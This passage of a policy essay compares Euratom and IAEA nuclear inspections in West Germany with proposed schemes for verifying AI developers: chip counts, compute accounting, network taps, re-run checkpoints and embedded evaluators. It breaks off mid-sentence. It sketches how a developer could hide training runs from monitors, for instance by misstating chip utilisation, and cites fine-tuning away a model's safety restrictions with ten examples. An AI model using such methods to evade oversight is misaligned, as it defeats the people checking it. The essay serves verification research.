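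A conspiracy on that scale was unlikely, because French and Dutch officials would have had to help West Germany towards a bomb that their own governments were determined to prevent, and keep quiet about it for years. A government putting pressure on a few Euratom inspectors, or a plant manager befriending them, was easier to imagine. The other Euratom inspectors and the IAEA's duplicate samples would then both be obstacles, provided that the compromised inspectors did not choose the samples.

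## Inspections in practice since 1977

IAEA inspectors first entered West German plants under the agreement in March 1977. By September, the Community's Council of Ministers had approved an inspection method for the most sensitive plants that differed from the Protocol's and gave the IAEA a much larger share of the work.

### Binding the companies

The 1973 agreement bound governments and the two inspectorates, but a fuel factory in Hanau was subject to Euratom's regulations. Two of these regulations, from 1959 and 1960, were still in force. According to Ozga's *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (2001), Regulation 7 required operators to declare the basic technical characteristics of their plants, and Regulation 8 required them to keep accounts of their material and report stocks and movements. Euratom worked from monthly summaries and compared what one plant had shipped with what the next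 had received. The IAEA wanted more detail, in the form of a material balance for each defined area of a plant.

The Commission therefore issued Regulation 3227/76 on 19 October 1976. It required companies to report by material balance area and take stock in a form the IAEA could use. It also let the Commission write "particular safeguard provisions" for each plant, covering, for example, where the operator measures material and how often he takes stock. Euratom negotiates the facility attachment with the IAEA but, as Ozga points out, does not negotiate the particular provisions. The Commission decides them after consulting the company.

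Without this regulation, the agreement would have had little effect inside a plant, because companies would have had no duty to keep records for any strategic points Euratom and the IAEA agreed on. The agreement therefore had to wait for the regulation, although the Commission could have acted faster and started drafting it in 1973.

### Why the IAEA wanted more inspectors

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in 1956, before the IAEA existed. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and described the explosion as peaceful. The IAEA had no right to inspect the reactor. But the test showed how quickly a civil plutonium stock could become a weapon, and countries supplying nuclear technology became much stricter.

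The inspection methods that Euratom and the IAEA had worked out in 1971 and 1972 now looked inadequate. They gave the IAEA 6 to 15 per cent of the maximum inspection man-days in the model agreement and had its inspectors mostly observe Euratom's inspectors. At a plant with large amounts of plutonium, IAEA officials would have had to vouch for the material after seeing it for a few weeks a year.

The IAEA could not rely on written reports alone, because they could arrive too late. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), which sets out the detailed rules for a similar agreement with Britain, allows up to 60 days after the end of the month for reporting a change in a plant's stock. If plutonium left a store on the first of the month, the IAEA might not hear of it for three months. The Agency wanted to detect a diversion of plutonium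 within weeks, so it needed people or instruments at the plant.

The old methods required the two organisations to review them in the light of experience, but they never did. The European Commission explained in 1979 that a revision might have jeopardised the "delicate compromises" reached after long and difficult discussions. The two sides instead left the 1972 text unchanged and agreed on a new practice alongside it. For Britain, which had no earlier text, they wrote new rules, which the Commission expected to produce the same results in practice as in the other member states. The British document is therefore also a good guide to what inspectors did in West Germany.

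### Joint teams

The new practice applied to enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, plants with significant quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and any others the two organisations chose. At each plant, a single team of Euratom and IAEA inspectors carried out all routine inspections. The team had no leader and divided the tasks among its members.

If a task needed more than one inspector, someone from each organisation had to be there. An inspector from either organisation could do a task that needed only one. Under the Protocol, an IAEA inspector would have watched a Euratom inspector weigh a container. Now the IAEA inspector could weigh it himself, and a Euratom inspector could weigh the next one with nobody from the IAEA in the room.

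The inspectors filled in a common set of working papers, checked the data together and made identical copies for Euratom's inspectorate in Luxembourg and the IAEA in Vienna. They planned the sampling together, but each organisation could have samples analysed for itself. They were to put one seal on a container instead of two once the organisations had a seal they both trusted. Each headquarters then evaluated the data and drew its own conclusion.

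Under this arrangement, Euratom and the IAEA drew separate conclusions from the same evidence. If a Euratom inspector wrote down a false weight, both headquarters would receive it. The IAEA's own inspectors guarded against this by working in the team every day and could choose to be present at any measurement that mattered. This protected the IAEA much better than occasional observation would have, though less well than repeating the work itself.

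Operators kept one of the advantages Bonn had bargained for, since requests to the plant normally went through the Euratom inspector. An IAEA inspector also attended when the Agency thought it necessary.

The 1979 document includes worked examples of how much inspection the new rules required. Under the model agreement's formula, 30 × √E, the ceiling is 520 man-days of inspection for a factory that makes mixed uranium and plutonium fuel from 300 kilograms of plutonium a year, and 949 for a reprocessing plant that handles 1,000 kilograms. The table compares the shares planned in 1972 with the new estimates.

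| Plant | Ceiling | Euratom, planned 1972 | IAEA, planned 1972 | Euratom, joint team | IAEA, joint team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed fuel factory, 300 kg plutonium a year | 520 | 104–260 | 31–78 | 530 | 500 |
| Reprocessing plant, 1,000 kg plutonium a year | 949 | 190–474 | 57–142 | 670 | 630 |

At the fuel factory, the IAEA's effort rose at least sixfold and nearly reached the ceiling. The two organisations together would spend 1,030 man-days there. The factory in the example runs for about 300 days a year, so its manager could expect an average of more than three inspectors each working day. Most would be counting, weighing, sampling or checking records. Euratom would spend 30 more man-days than the IAEA, 20 of them supervising the cleaning of the plant before stocktaking and ten on the stocktaking itself.

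The figures are less exact than they look. Those for the fuel factory include 100 man-days for each organisation to inspect further strategic points, a number marked in a note as an assumption. Even so, it is clear that the Euratom states, which had bargained for a light IAEA presence in exactly these plants, gave up most of that advantage within months of the agreement's entry into force.

### The West German law of 1980

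A West German company still had no duty under national law to let an IAEA inspector in. Euratom's regulations covered only Euratom's inspectors, and the 1973 agreement bound the state, which generally needs an act of parliament to impose a duty on a private firm. For nearly three years, IAEA inspections depended on the companies' cooperation.

The West German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973*, proposed to define the rights and duties of those who had to accept IAEA safeguards. The Bundestag passed it, and the law took effect in 1980.

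In its comments to the Bundestag on the bill, the technology committee passed on complaints that IAEA inspections hindered plant operators and restricted their work. It conceded that the problem lay more in the agreement than in the bill. The joint teams had evidently not convinced the operators that the government had kept its 1974 promise to spare them double inspection.

Germany has since replaced the law with one that also covers the Additional Protocol. Section 2 of the new law, reproduced in gesetze.legal's *§ 2 VerifZusAusfG*, limits what inspectors may do. Safeguards may serve only to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to explosives and that there is no undeclared material or activity. They do not include measures that disturb or delay a company's work more than necessary, or that endanger the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information.

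An operator who has to tolerate only safeguards can refuse a request outside this definition. If an inspector asked to photograph the presses in a fuel factory, for instance, the company could object that the pictures would reveal its process. It could also object to halting production for a recount if it considered the disruption unnecessary.

The two grounds for objection differ in strength. An inspector can defend a disruptive measure by arguing that the disruption is necessary, but the clause on secrets contains no such exception. On its wording, a company could object to a measure that endangered a secret even if the inspectors had no other way to do their job. But German law cannot reduce Germany's obligations to the IAEA. If an objection stopped the Agency from verifying the material, the Agency could take the matter up with Euratom and the German government, and its Board could ultimately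 decide that the measure was essential. An objection therefore gives a company time and a hearing but does not let it veto the measure.

### A locked hall at Almelo

Enrichment plants posed the hardest problem, because inspectors had to work in the same room as the company's secrets. An inspector who enters the hall can count the centrifuges and use the accounts to work out the output of each machine. He can also see how tall they are and how the pipes connect them. Urenco also had to keep this knowledge from governments that might want a bomb, and Khan's access to Almelo had shown how much damage one visitor could do.

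Without entering the centrifuge hall, inspectors can't rule out that the operator is making bomb-grade uranium there. Access was already an urgent question when the agreement took effect, because the first Urenco plants, one Dutch and one West German, had started up at Almelo in 1972. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript of interviews, the former IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that an American working for him went to Almelo and asked to enter. The company refused, and "all hell breaks loose". Inspectors could work outside the hall, but from there they could not give any assurance about higher enrichment.

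In November 1980 Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany, the United States, Japan and Australia, the countries that had centrifuge technology, set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The IAEA and Euratom also took part. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, describes the project's task as finding effective and credible safeguards that would protect sensitive information and keep the burden on the operator small.

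*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reconstructs the talks from documents released by the American, British and German governments. It finds that the three Urenco governments, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, struggled throughout the first year to agree on a common position. By late 1981 London and Bonn feared that the Dutch would conclude a facility attachment for Almelo on their own. The Dutch had used the same threat in 1967 to get Bonn to accept IAEA verification at all.

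Walker concedes that Urenco's three-nation structure arguably slowed the search for a safeguards approach at Almelo. He thinks the result was still better than one the Dutch might have negotiated alone, partly because joint ownership makes it harder for any one partner to misuse the plant.

According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project concluded on 4 February 1983 that inspectors should have "limited frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls. The same rules were to apply to every country with centrifuge technology. This mattered to companies because none wanted to open its halls while a competitor's stayed closed.

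### Inside the cascade hall

Under this approach, IAEA inspectors may enter the hall unannounced 4 to 12 times a year, depending on the plant's design. The operator must admit them within two hours of a request. This is enough time to put away drawings or cover a machine under repair, but not to reconnect thousands of centrifuges.

A cascade is a set of centrifuges connected in stages, each of which enriches the uranium a little further. A plant that makes reactor fuel has many machines side by side in each stage and relatively few stages. To make bomb-grade uranium, an operator could rearrange the pipes so that the gas passes through more stages. He could also leave the pipes alone and feed the enriched gas through the same machines again and again. According to the IAEA, inspectors may look for both in four ways, depending on the plant:

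- They compare the layout of the cascade, and the pipes that pass through the walls of the hall, with drawings, photographs or other records.
- They measure radiation to assess the enrichment of the gas.
- They take samples of the gas at certain points.
- They seal certain valves and pipe joints.

None of these requires inspectors to see the inside of a centrifuge, where the most valuable secrets are. They look at the pipes, because operators can't change the enrichment of the product much without changing the pipes or how they use them. The visits do reveal the number and size of the machines, which the project accepted as a necessary consequence of access. Outside the hall, inspectors also watch for unexplained changes in gas flow and in the ratio of product to waste.

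The radiation test measures a gamma ray of a particular energy that uranium-235 gives off. The strength of the ray shows how much uranium-235 is in the pipe, and an inspector who also knows the total amount of uranium in the pipe can calculate the enrichment. The figure doesn't have to be exact. A plant licensed for 5 per cent has no reason to contain uranium at 90 per cent, and the instrument only has to distinguish between these two levels, which differ eighteenfold. The test doesn't reveal how fast the rotors spin or what they are made of.

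The test was difficult in practice because the gas in the pipes is very thin and gives a weak signal, and uranium stuck to the walls gives off the same rays. *The development and experience of safeguards*, a 1987 conference paper about the Dutch and West German plants, reported that research on measurements in the halls would continue. The operators said they would welcome any method that quickly and reliably confirmed low enrichment, but experts still disagreed about whether that was possible. In the 1990s the IAEA added swabs, which can pick up particles of highly enriched uranium long after the gas has gone.

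Visits to the cascade hall took little of the inspectors' time. The IAEA estimated that a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year needed 116 man-days of inspection, and only 12 of these were for the hall. The rest were for weighing, sampling and sealing the steel cylinders that hold nearly all the plant's uranium.

### How many visits are enough

The IAEA based the frequency of inspections on two estimates: how long an operator would need to rearrange the cascade, and how long it would then take to make enough uranium for a bomb. It counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough. That is about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent, and making it from natural uranium takes roughly 5,800 units of separative work, with waste at 0.25 per cent. The 1,000-tonne plant can do a million units a year, so it could finish in about two days using all its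 machines. An operator who used only a tenth of them, to keep up normal deliveries, would need three weeks. Starting with reactor fuel at 3 per cent would cut that to about one week, but the operator would have to take more than a tonne of fuel from stocks that the inspectors check.

These times assume a perfectly efficient cascade, so a real one would be slower. The operator must also rearrange the pipes first and put them back afterwards. If the whole operation takes T = 30 days and inspectors come at random times, the chance of at least one visit during it is 1 − e^(−nT/365), where n is the number of visits a year.

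| Length of the operation | Chance of a visit, 4 a year | Chance of a visit, 12 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 63% |
| 60 days | 48% | 86% |
| 90 days | 63% | 95% |

Twelve visits a year seriously deter an operator who needs two or three months, but four visits leave him a fair chance of going undetected even then. An inspector must also recognise what he sees, which is why the drawings and photographs matter. Larger plants make the problem worse. The German Urenco plant at Gronau now has a capacity of more than 3,000 tonnes, so its operator could match the three weeks in the example with only about a thirtieth of its machines.

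The visits were also designed to detect highly enriched uranium, and were less suited to finding extra reactor fuel made from undeclared uranium. A newer approach deals with this by collecting data on the cylinders continuously, even when no inspector is at the plant. It still includes unannounced visits, partly because inspectors have to check that the data are genuine.

When the IAEA wrote its account in January 1985, it had no practical experience of visits to this type of room and was still negotiating how to introduce them. By the end of 1987, about ten years after the agreement entered into force, inspectors were making the visits at Almelo and Gronau under agreed facility attachments.

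### Too many inspectors

By the late 1980s the complaint about double inspection had become hard to dismiss. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 paper by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, described the duplication. At two factories making plutonium fuel, the joint teams required 650 and about 400 man-days a year from the IAEA alone. A West German factory that made ordinary low-enriched fuel had no joint team, and the IAEA was supposed only to observe, but it still spent 450 man-days a year there.

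The last figure is the most surprising, since observation was meant to limit the IAEA's presence. A likely reason is that an IAEA observer had to be there whenever Euratom inspected, so the IAEA's effort grew with Euratom's schedule rather than with its own needs.

The two organisations also took samples for separate laboratories. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Community and Euratom probably took at least as many, although half the total would have been enough. Each organisation was developing its own video surveillance system. A joint review in 1991 concluded that inspection in the Community was far more intensive than elsewhere and wasted the IAEA's resources.

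The Liaison Committee, which the Protocol had created for disputes like this, set up a working group in September 1991. The group recommended dropping both observation and joint teams. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed an agreement in Brussels on a New Partnership Approach.

Its central rule was "one job, one person". When a task needed only one inspector, either organisation could supply him, and the other relied on his result. Joint teams had often worked this way already, but it now became the norm. The agreement also provided for shared laboratories, joint training and research, and instruments to replace inspectors where possible. Each organisation was to use quality checks to satisfy itself that it could trust the other's work.

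Blix knew that some IAEA members would see this as handing over the Agency's job. In June 1992 he told the Board that he assumed it would accept a genuine partnership but not an arrangement "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA had to have access to all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions.

Light-water power reactors are one example of how the rule works. The agreement covered 40 that used no plutonium fuel. Inspectors take stock once a year and make three shorter visits at quarterly intervals. One inspector from either organisation can make each shorter visit. Cameras watch the reactor between inspections. If a Euratom inspector installs a camera, the IAEA needs to know that the pictures come from the right reactor, so the sealed camera unit contains a device that records its location. Staff from both organisations review the pictures together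 in Luxembourg.

| Where | IAEA man-days a year before | After the New Partnership Approach |
|---|---|---|
| First plutonium fuel factory | about 650 | 330 |
| Second plutonium fuel factory | about 410 | 290 in 1993, 150 planned |
| German low-enriched fuel factory | 450 | 65 |
| All plants under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

Better organisation accounted for only part of the saving. Thorstensen and Chitumbo note that two large plants had shut down and the first fuel factory was not fully operating. The German low-enriched fuel factory is the cleanest comparison, and the IAEA cut its effort there by 86 per cent. The Agency used some of the time it saved to carry out inspections in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

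For operators, this arrangement came closer than any other since the 1960s to what Bonn had asked for in that decade. Plant managers saw fewer inspectors and no longer faced conflicting demands from them. The IAEA could rely heavily on Euratom's work because it had by then spent fifteen years measuring material alongside Euratom's inspectors, though it kept the right to do any job itself.

### The system today

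The 1973 agreement has grown from seven states to 26, with Croatia the last to join. It now covers every member of the European Union except France, which has its own agreement because it has nuclear weapons. After the Additional Protocol took effect in 2004, the IAEA spent several years checking for undeclared activity in these countries. Around 2010 it introduced lighter routine inspections across the Union, with more visits at short notice. Euratom still carries out its own inspections because its treaty requires it to check that companies use nuclear material as they declared.

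Companies now report under Regulation 302/2005, which replaced the 1976 regulation, though the Commission has drafted a successor that may since have replaced it. Since the 1950s, the Commission has written the regulations, the Council has approved them, and the Commission has then set the particular provisions for each plant.

There is much less left to inspect in Germany. The plutonium factory at Hanau and the reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe closed in the early 1990s, and the last power reactors shut down in April 2023. Inspectors now mainly visit spent fuel stores, a fuel factory at Lingen and the enrichment plant at Gronau.

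Urenco, whose staff once turned inspectors away from the hall at Almelo, now helps to train them. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* reported that the company was bringing a disused centrifuge plant in north-west England back into service so that the IAEA could test equipment and train inspectors there. The British, Dutch, German and American governments are partners in the project, which was due to be fully operational in 2025. Urenco describes centrifuge technology as complex and challenging to verify. At Capenhurst, inspectors can practise on real cascades without disturbing a working plant or collecting data from one.

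## Inspecting AI developers without exposing their secrets

Inspectors at an advanced AI company could expose four kinds of secret. The most valuable are the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. The others are the company's training methods, its data (including customers' conversations with the model), and the security arrangements that protect all of these.

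West German managers worried mainly about losing their methods. An inspector who noted the height of a centrifuge had only a clue, and even Khan, who learned far more at Almelo, needed years and a government's money to build a working plant. Stolen model weights need no such development. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card. The thief would need expensive chips to run the model for many users, and the copy would lose value as better models appeared, but he could use it almost at once. The theft would also not show up in anyone's accounts, because the owner would still have the weights.

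Training methods are more like centrifuge designs, except that an inspector could remember some of them and pass them on in a sentence. Figures for compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, can also reveal methods. A competitor who knows how much compute went into a model can test its capabilities and judge how efficiently the company trains. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

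Inspectors can also lose secrets to thieves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at its expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believed nobody had obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An inspectorate that held several companies' model weights would attract much more capable attackers.

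### Counting chips

The Karlsruhe scientists had inspectors follow the nuclear material because nobody can make a bomb without it. Researchers who study AI verification have looked for a similar input and mostly chosen the specialised chips on which companies train large models. Only a few companies can make these chips. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, while each of the controlled dual-use goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

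*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a count in which inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Governments could start immediately if they let the inspectors in. Alternatively, each chip could prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

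Physical inspection is the most mature part of any scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors, while only four include checks built into the chips.

Inspectors can learn from a chip count what a company could do with its chips, but not what it did. To check their actual use, inspectors would need "compute accounting", in which the data centre keeps a register of its work and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. This works like a nuclear material balance, and the size of the tolerable error again determines what inspectors can detect.

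Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 from 2022 achieves at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The centre has 876 million chip-hours a year.

| Size of training run, in operations | Chip-hours needed | Share of the centre's year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25, where the EU presumes systemic risk | 7 million | 0.8% |
| 2 × 10^25, Belfield's figure for GPT-4 (2023) | 14 million | 1.6% |
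| 10^26, a common threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024 | 69 million | 7.9% |
| 10^27 | 694 million | 79% |

An unexplained 2 per cent of the compute would be enough to train GPT-4 again, but a run of 10^27 operations would be almost impossible to hide in the compute records. Compute accounting is therefore better at catching the largest runs than at enforcing a low limit.

The error could easily exceed 2 per cent. If the operator claims that its training software reaches 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed when it really reaches 50, the declared work takes only four fifths of the declared time. That leaves 175 million chip-hours, enough for a secret run of about 3 × 10^26 operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best achievable use of a cluster among the problems that researchers still have to solve. To check the operator's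 claim, inspectors would have to find out how well its software works, which is one of the secrets they are not supposed to learn.

### Monitored links and power meters

In nuclear plants, inspectors could stay at strategic points because plutonium had to pass through them. In a data centre, the closest equivalents are the links between chips, because thousands of chips must exchange data continually during a large training run. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that both sides have examined, which would intercept this traffic and compare it with the declared work.

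An AI cluster's raw traffic would reveal almost everything, so inspectors need a way to record it without exposing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway device that captures and processes a cluster's traffic for later verification. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the data, and the data can't be recovered from it. If inspectors hold only the codes, the developer can keep the data on its own premises. If it later handed over different data, the codes would no longer match.

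Limiting the capacity of the links might be simpler than reading the traffic on them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and a very slow connection to the outside. Users' questions and the model's answers need little capacity, because a word of text takes up only a few bytes. But groups that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full exchange at one byte per parameter would be a terabyte, which would take more than eleven days over a link that carries one megabyte a second.

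The same limit would make stealing the weights just as slow. Companies therefore have their own reason to want it, whereas West German operators had no such reason to want most of what they had to accept. Inspectors would need to see and monitor the cabling, but they would not need access to the company's code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build the system with minor changes to existing technology. A developer might still find ways to train with less communication, so inspectors would have to review the limit regularly.

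Power meters would reveal the least. They show how hard the chips are working, but an operator can run useless calculations to make one activity look like another. The Karlsruhe group faced the same problem with its calorimeter, because another source of heat could falsify its readings. Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could identify the type of work from power readings if a government was determined to cheat, unless the inspectors could see the code for a time and learn which power pattern each program produced.

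The chips could also keep records. Many already have security features that check their software when they start up or encrypt data while they work with it. Baker and colleagues think these features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but the inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector would be unlikely to accept a log from an American chip without being able to check the chip's design.

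None of these devices is ready to withstand a government that wants to defeat it. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent monitoring on or beside the chips until research makes substantial progress. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The 2026 gateway design, a related idea, was still schematic. The black boxes of the 1970s were similarly delayed, also because the inspected party owns the building where the device has to work.

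An inspector walking through a data centre would learn less than in a centrifuge hall, because the inspector would see racks and cables but not the valuable information inside the chips. Rules for entry would therefore be easier to write than those for Almelo, but rules for the inspector's equipment would be much harder to write.

### Re-running pieces of the work

The IAEA checked Euratom's analyses with a few duplicate samples. An AI inspector could similarly repeat randomly chosen pieces of a developer's declared work. While training a model, a developer regularly saves the model's weights as checkpoints. The inspector would pick two successive checkpoints, repeat the declared calculation from the first with the declared data, and see whether the result matched the second. As with uranium, the developer would have to commit to its records before the inspector chose which checkpoints to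 test.

The calculation is the same as for duplicate samples. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a false piece in a run of 1,000 pieces, the inspector would have to repeat 22 of them if a tenth were false, which would add 2 per cent to the compute used. If only ten pieces were false, the inspector would have to repeat about a fifth of the run.

Running the same calculation twice on many chips can give slightly different results, because rounding errors depend on the order of the operations. Inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a cheating developer could try to keep its deviations small enough to be accepted. It could also prepare code and data that pass a partial check but conceal the purpose of the run. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

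Confidentiality is a harder problem at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. The IAEA could take a few grams of uranium to its laboratory without taking anything useful to a competitor or a bomb-maker. But an AI inspector needs a checkpoint, which contains the whole model, as well as some of the training data and the code. The repeat run therefore has to take place on a small cluster that both sides trust to be secure. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues see building it as a task for further research.

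One partial solution is a protected area inside a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved and encrypts the data those programs process. An inspector could use it to test a model without obtaining its weights and to confirm that it is the model the company has released. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions soon, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough to resist a powerful state.

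### National inspectors and an international check

Belfield's scheme has the same two layers as the 1973 agreement. National regulators would require companies to announce large training runs and submit risk assessments. An International AI Agency would then check whether each country's system met common standards. The agency could grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes. The first governments in the network created their institutes to test models.

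Data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on their chip use. One option is to send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return the answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor can detect this without learning anything about the calculation. Regulators might carry out inspections later.

Belfield's proposal also gives countries a reason to join, because only states with a certified system could buy the most advanced chips. The NPT similarly allowed exports of nuclear material only under safeguards. West Germany's dependence on American uranium helped bring it to an agreement, and most countries depend at least as heavily on foreign chips.

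The two countries whose compliance matters most would be hard to pressure through chip exports. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, by performance, in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The United States also controls much of the chip supply. A scheme that relied on chip exports would therefore work best on countries with the least to inspect, much as the NPT required West Germany to accept inspections but left them voluntary for the United States.

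A national institute would also be a weaker first layer than Euratom because it would check its own country's companies, as did the Japanese inspectorate that the United States refused to treat as Euratom's equal. An international body would therefore have to do more of its own checks. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to Euratom in this respect because its staff come from many member states. However, most of the largest developers are American or Chinese, so few of their main sites would be in the EU.

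An inspectorate also needs time to earn trust. Euratom's inspectors started work around 1960, but the IAEA did not routinely rely on them until 1992. Belfield expects new AI institutions to take years or decades to build, but argues that governments could proceed in small steps. The slow pace is a serious objection if the models governments worry about arrive in a few years.

### Where compute differs from plutonium

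An inspector can discover a theft of plutonium a year later because the material is still missing. Chips, however, look the same after a calculation as before it, so inspectors who arrive afterwards depend on records made at the time. Occasional stocktaking, the basis of the Karlsruhe method, would verify the number of chips but not how they were used.

The second difference is that software keeps improving. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^25 a little over three years later. Governments would have to lower their threshold repeatedly, and each time more data centres would fall under inspection. Gomes points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a model in January 2025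 that it claimed rivalled the leading ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American restrictions on chip exports.

Counting chips would not detect some dangerous changes to a model, because they need very little compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety restrictions by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper from June 2026, considers agreements that would limit the research itself. Such agreements would address improvements in software more directly, but they would take inspectors to the experiments and ideas that companies most want to hide. The paper also warns that evaders could use work of this kind as a guide and that someone could use the verification methods to do harm.

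Hidden data centres raise the same problem as Iraq's undeclared buildings. Scher and Thiergart think that governments would do better to track chips from the factory onwards than to search for secret sites. They warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run, so even fairly small sites would need monitoring. According to Gomes, a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025 had smuggled at least 160 million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At an assumed price of 30,000 dollars each, that is over 5,000 chips, enough for one such cluster. Six of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* therefore include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can ask to visit a suspicious place at short notice.

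Inspectors also need to know what they are looking for. The IAEA checks whether nuclear material has gone to weapons, but governments have not agreed on what an AI company must not do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science cannot yet support the audits people are discussing. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Baker and colleagues note that even perfect proof that a company stayed under a compute limit would not show that the limit reduced the risk.

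This is a stronger objection than the lack of secure devices. An inspector could confirm that a developer ran an agreed test on the right model, but the test could still be a bad one. Some narrower promises are easier to check, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a commitment to test a model before releasing it.

### How inspection of biological weapons failed

Bonn's concern for its secrets led to limits on nuclear inspectors, and a similar concern helped to prevent inspections for biological weapons altogether. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and production of such weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

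From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated in Geneva over a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. States would have declared certain laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to these sites to check the declarations, and could have investigated if one state accused another of cheating. The host would have had considerable control over what visitors saw.

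American pharmaceutical companies opposed routine visits and wanted inspectors to come only when there was evidence of a breach. Their fear was closer to that of AI companies than to that of Siemens or ALKEM. Many drugs are made with specially bred microbes or cells, and a sample from a production tank might contain living ones. A competitor could grow them and have what it needed to make the drug, much as a thief who steals a model's weights has the model.

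In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without helping to catch cheats. The other governments did not want to continue without the United States, and the negotiations never resumed.

Protecting industry was not the only reason. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce germs, to study the threat. Declarations and visits might have drawn attention to such work. As in Bonn, people with different motives could all argue for protecting trade secrets.

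The industry's case was also easier to make because the inspections were weak. A plant that makes vaccines can make germs for weapons, and staff can clean out a tank within hours. As with compute, no material balance could show a loss. The companies were therefore being asked to accept a real risk to their secrets in return for visits that might prove little.

American chemical manufacturers, by contrast, helped to work out the inspection rules of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, held trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. They wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons, and the convention restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. Pharmaceutical companies would have lost nothing if the biological protocol failed, whereas West German reactor operators could have lost their fuel if their government had refused all inspection.

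AI companies could either accept inspection or resist it. The leading American developers don't depend on a foreign supplier that could demand inspection, but they depend on customers, investors and governments that are increasingly nervous about their products. In 2026 some of them began to admit inspectors they had chosen themselves.

### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testers mostly worked on the developers' terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. OpenAI has defended outside testing as a protection against "self-confirmation", but readers can't tell how much of that protection remains when the tested company approves the report.

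In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

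Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less:

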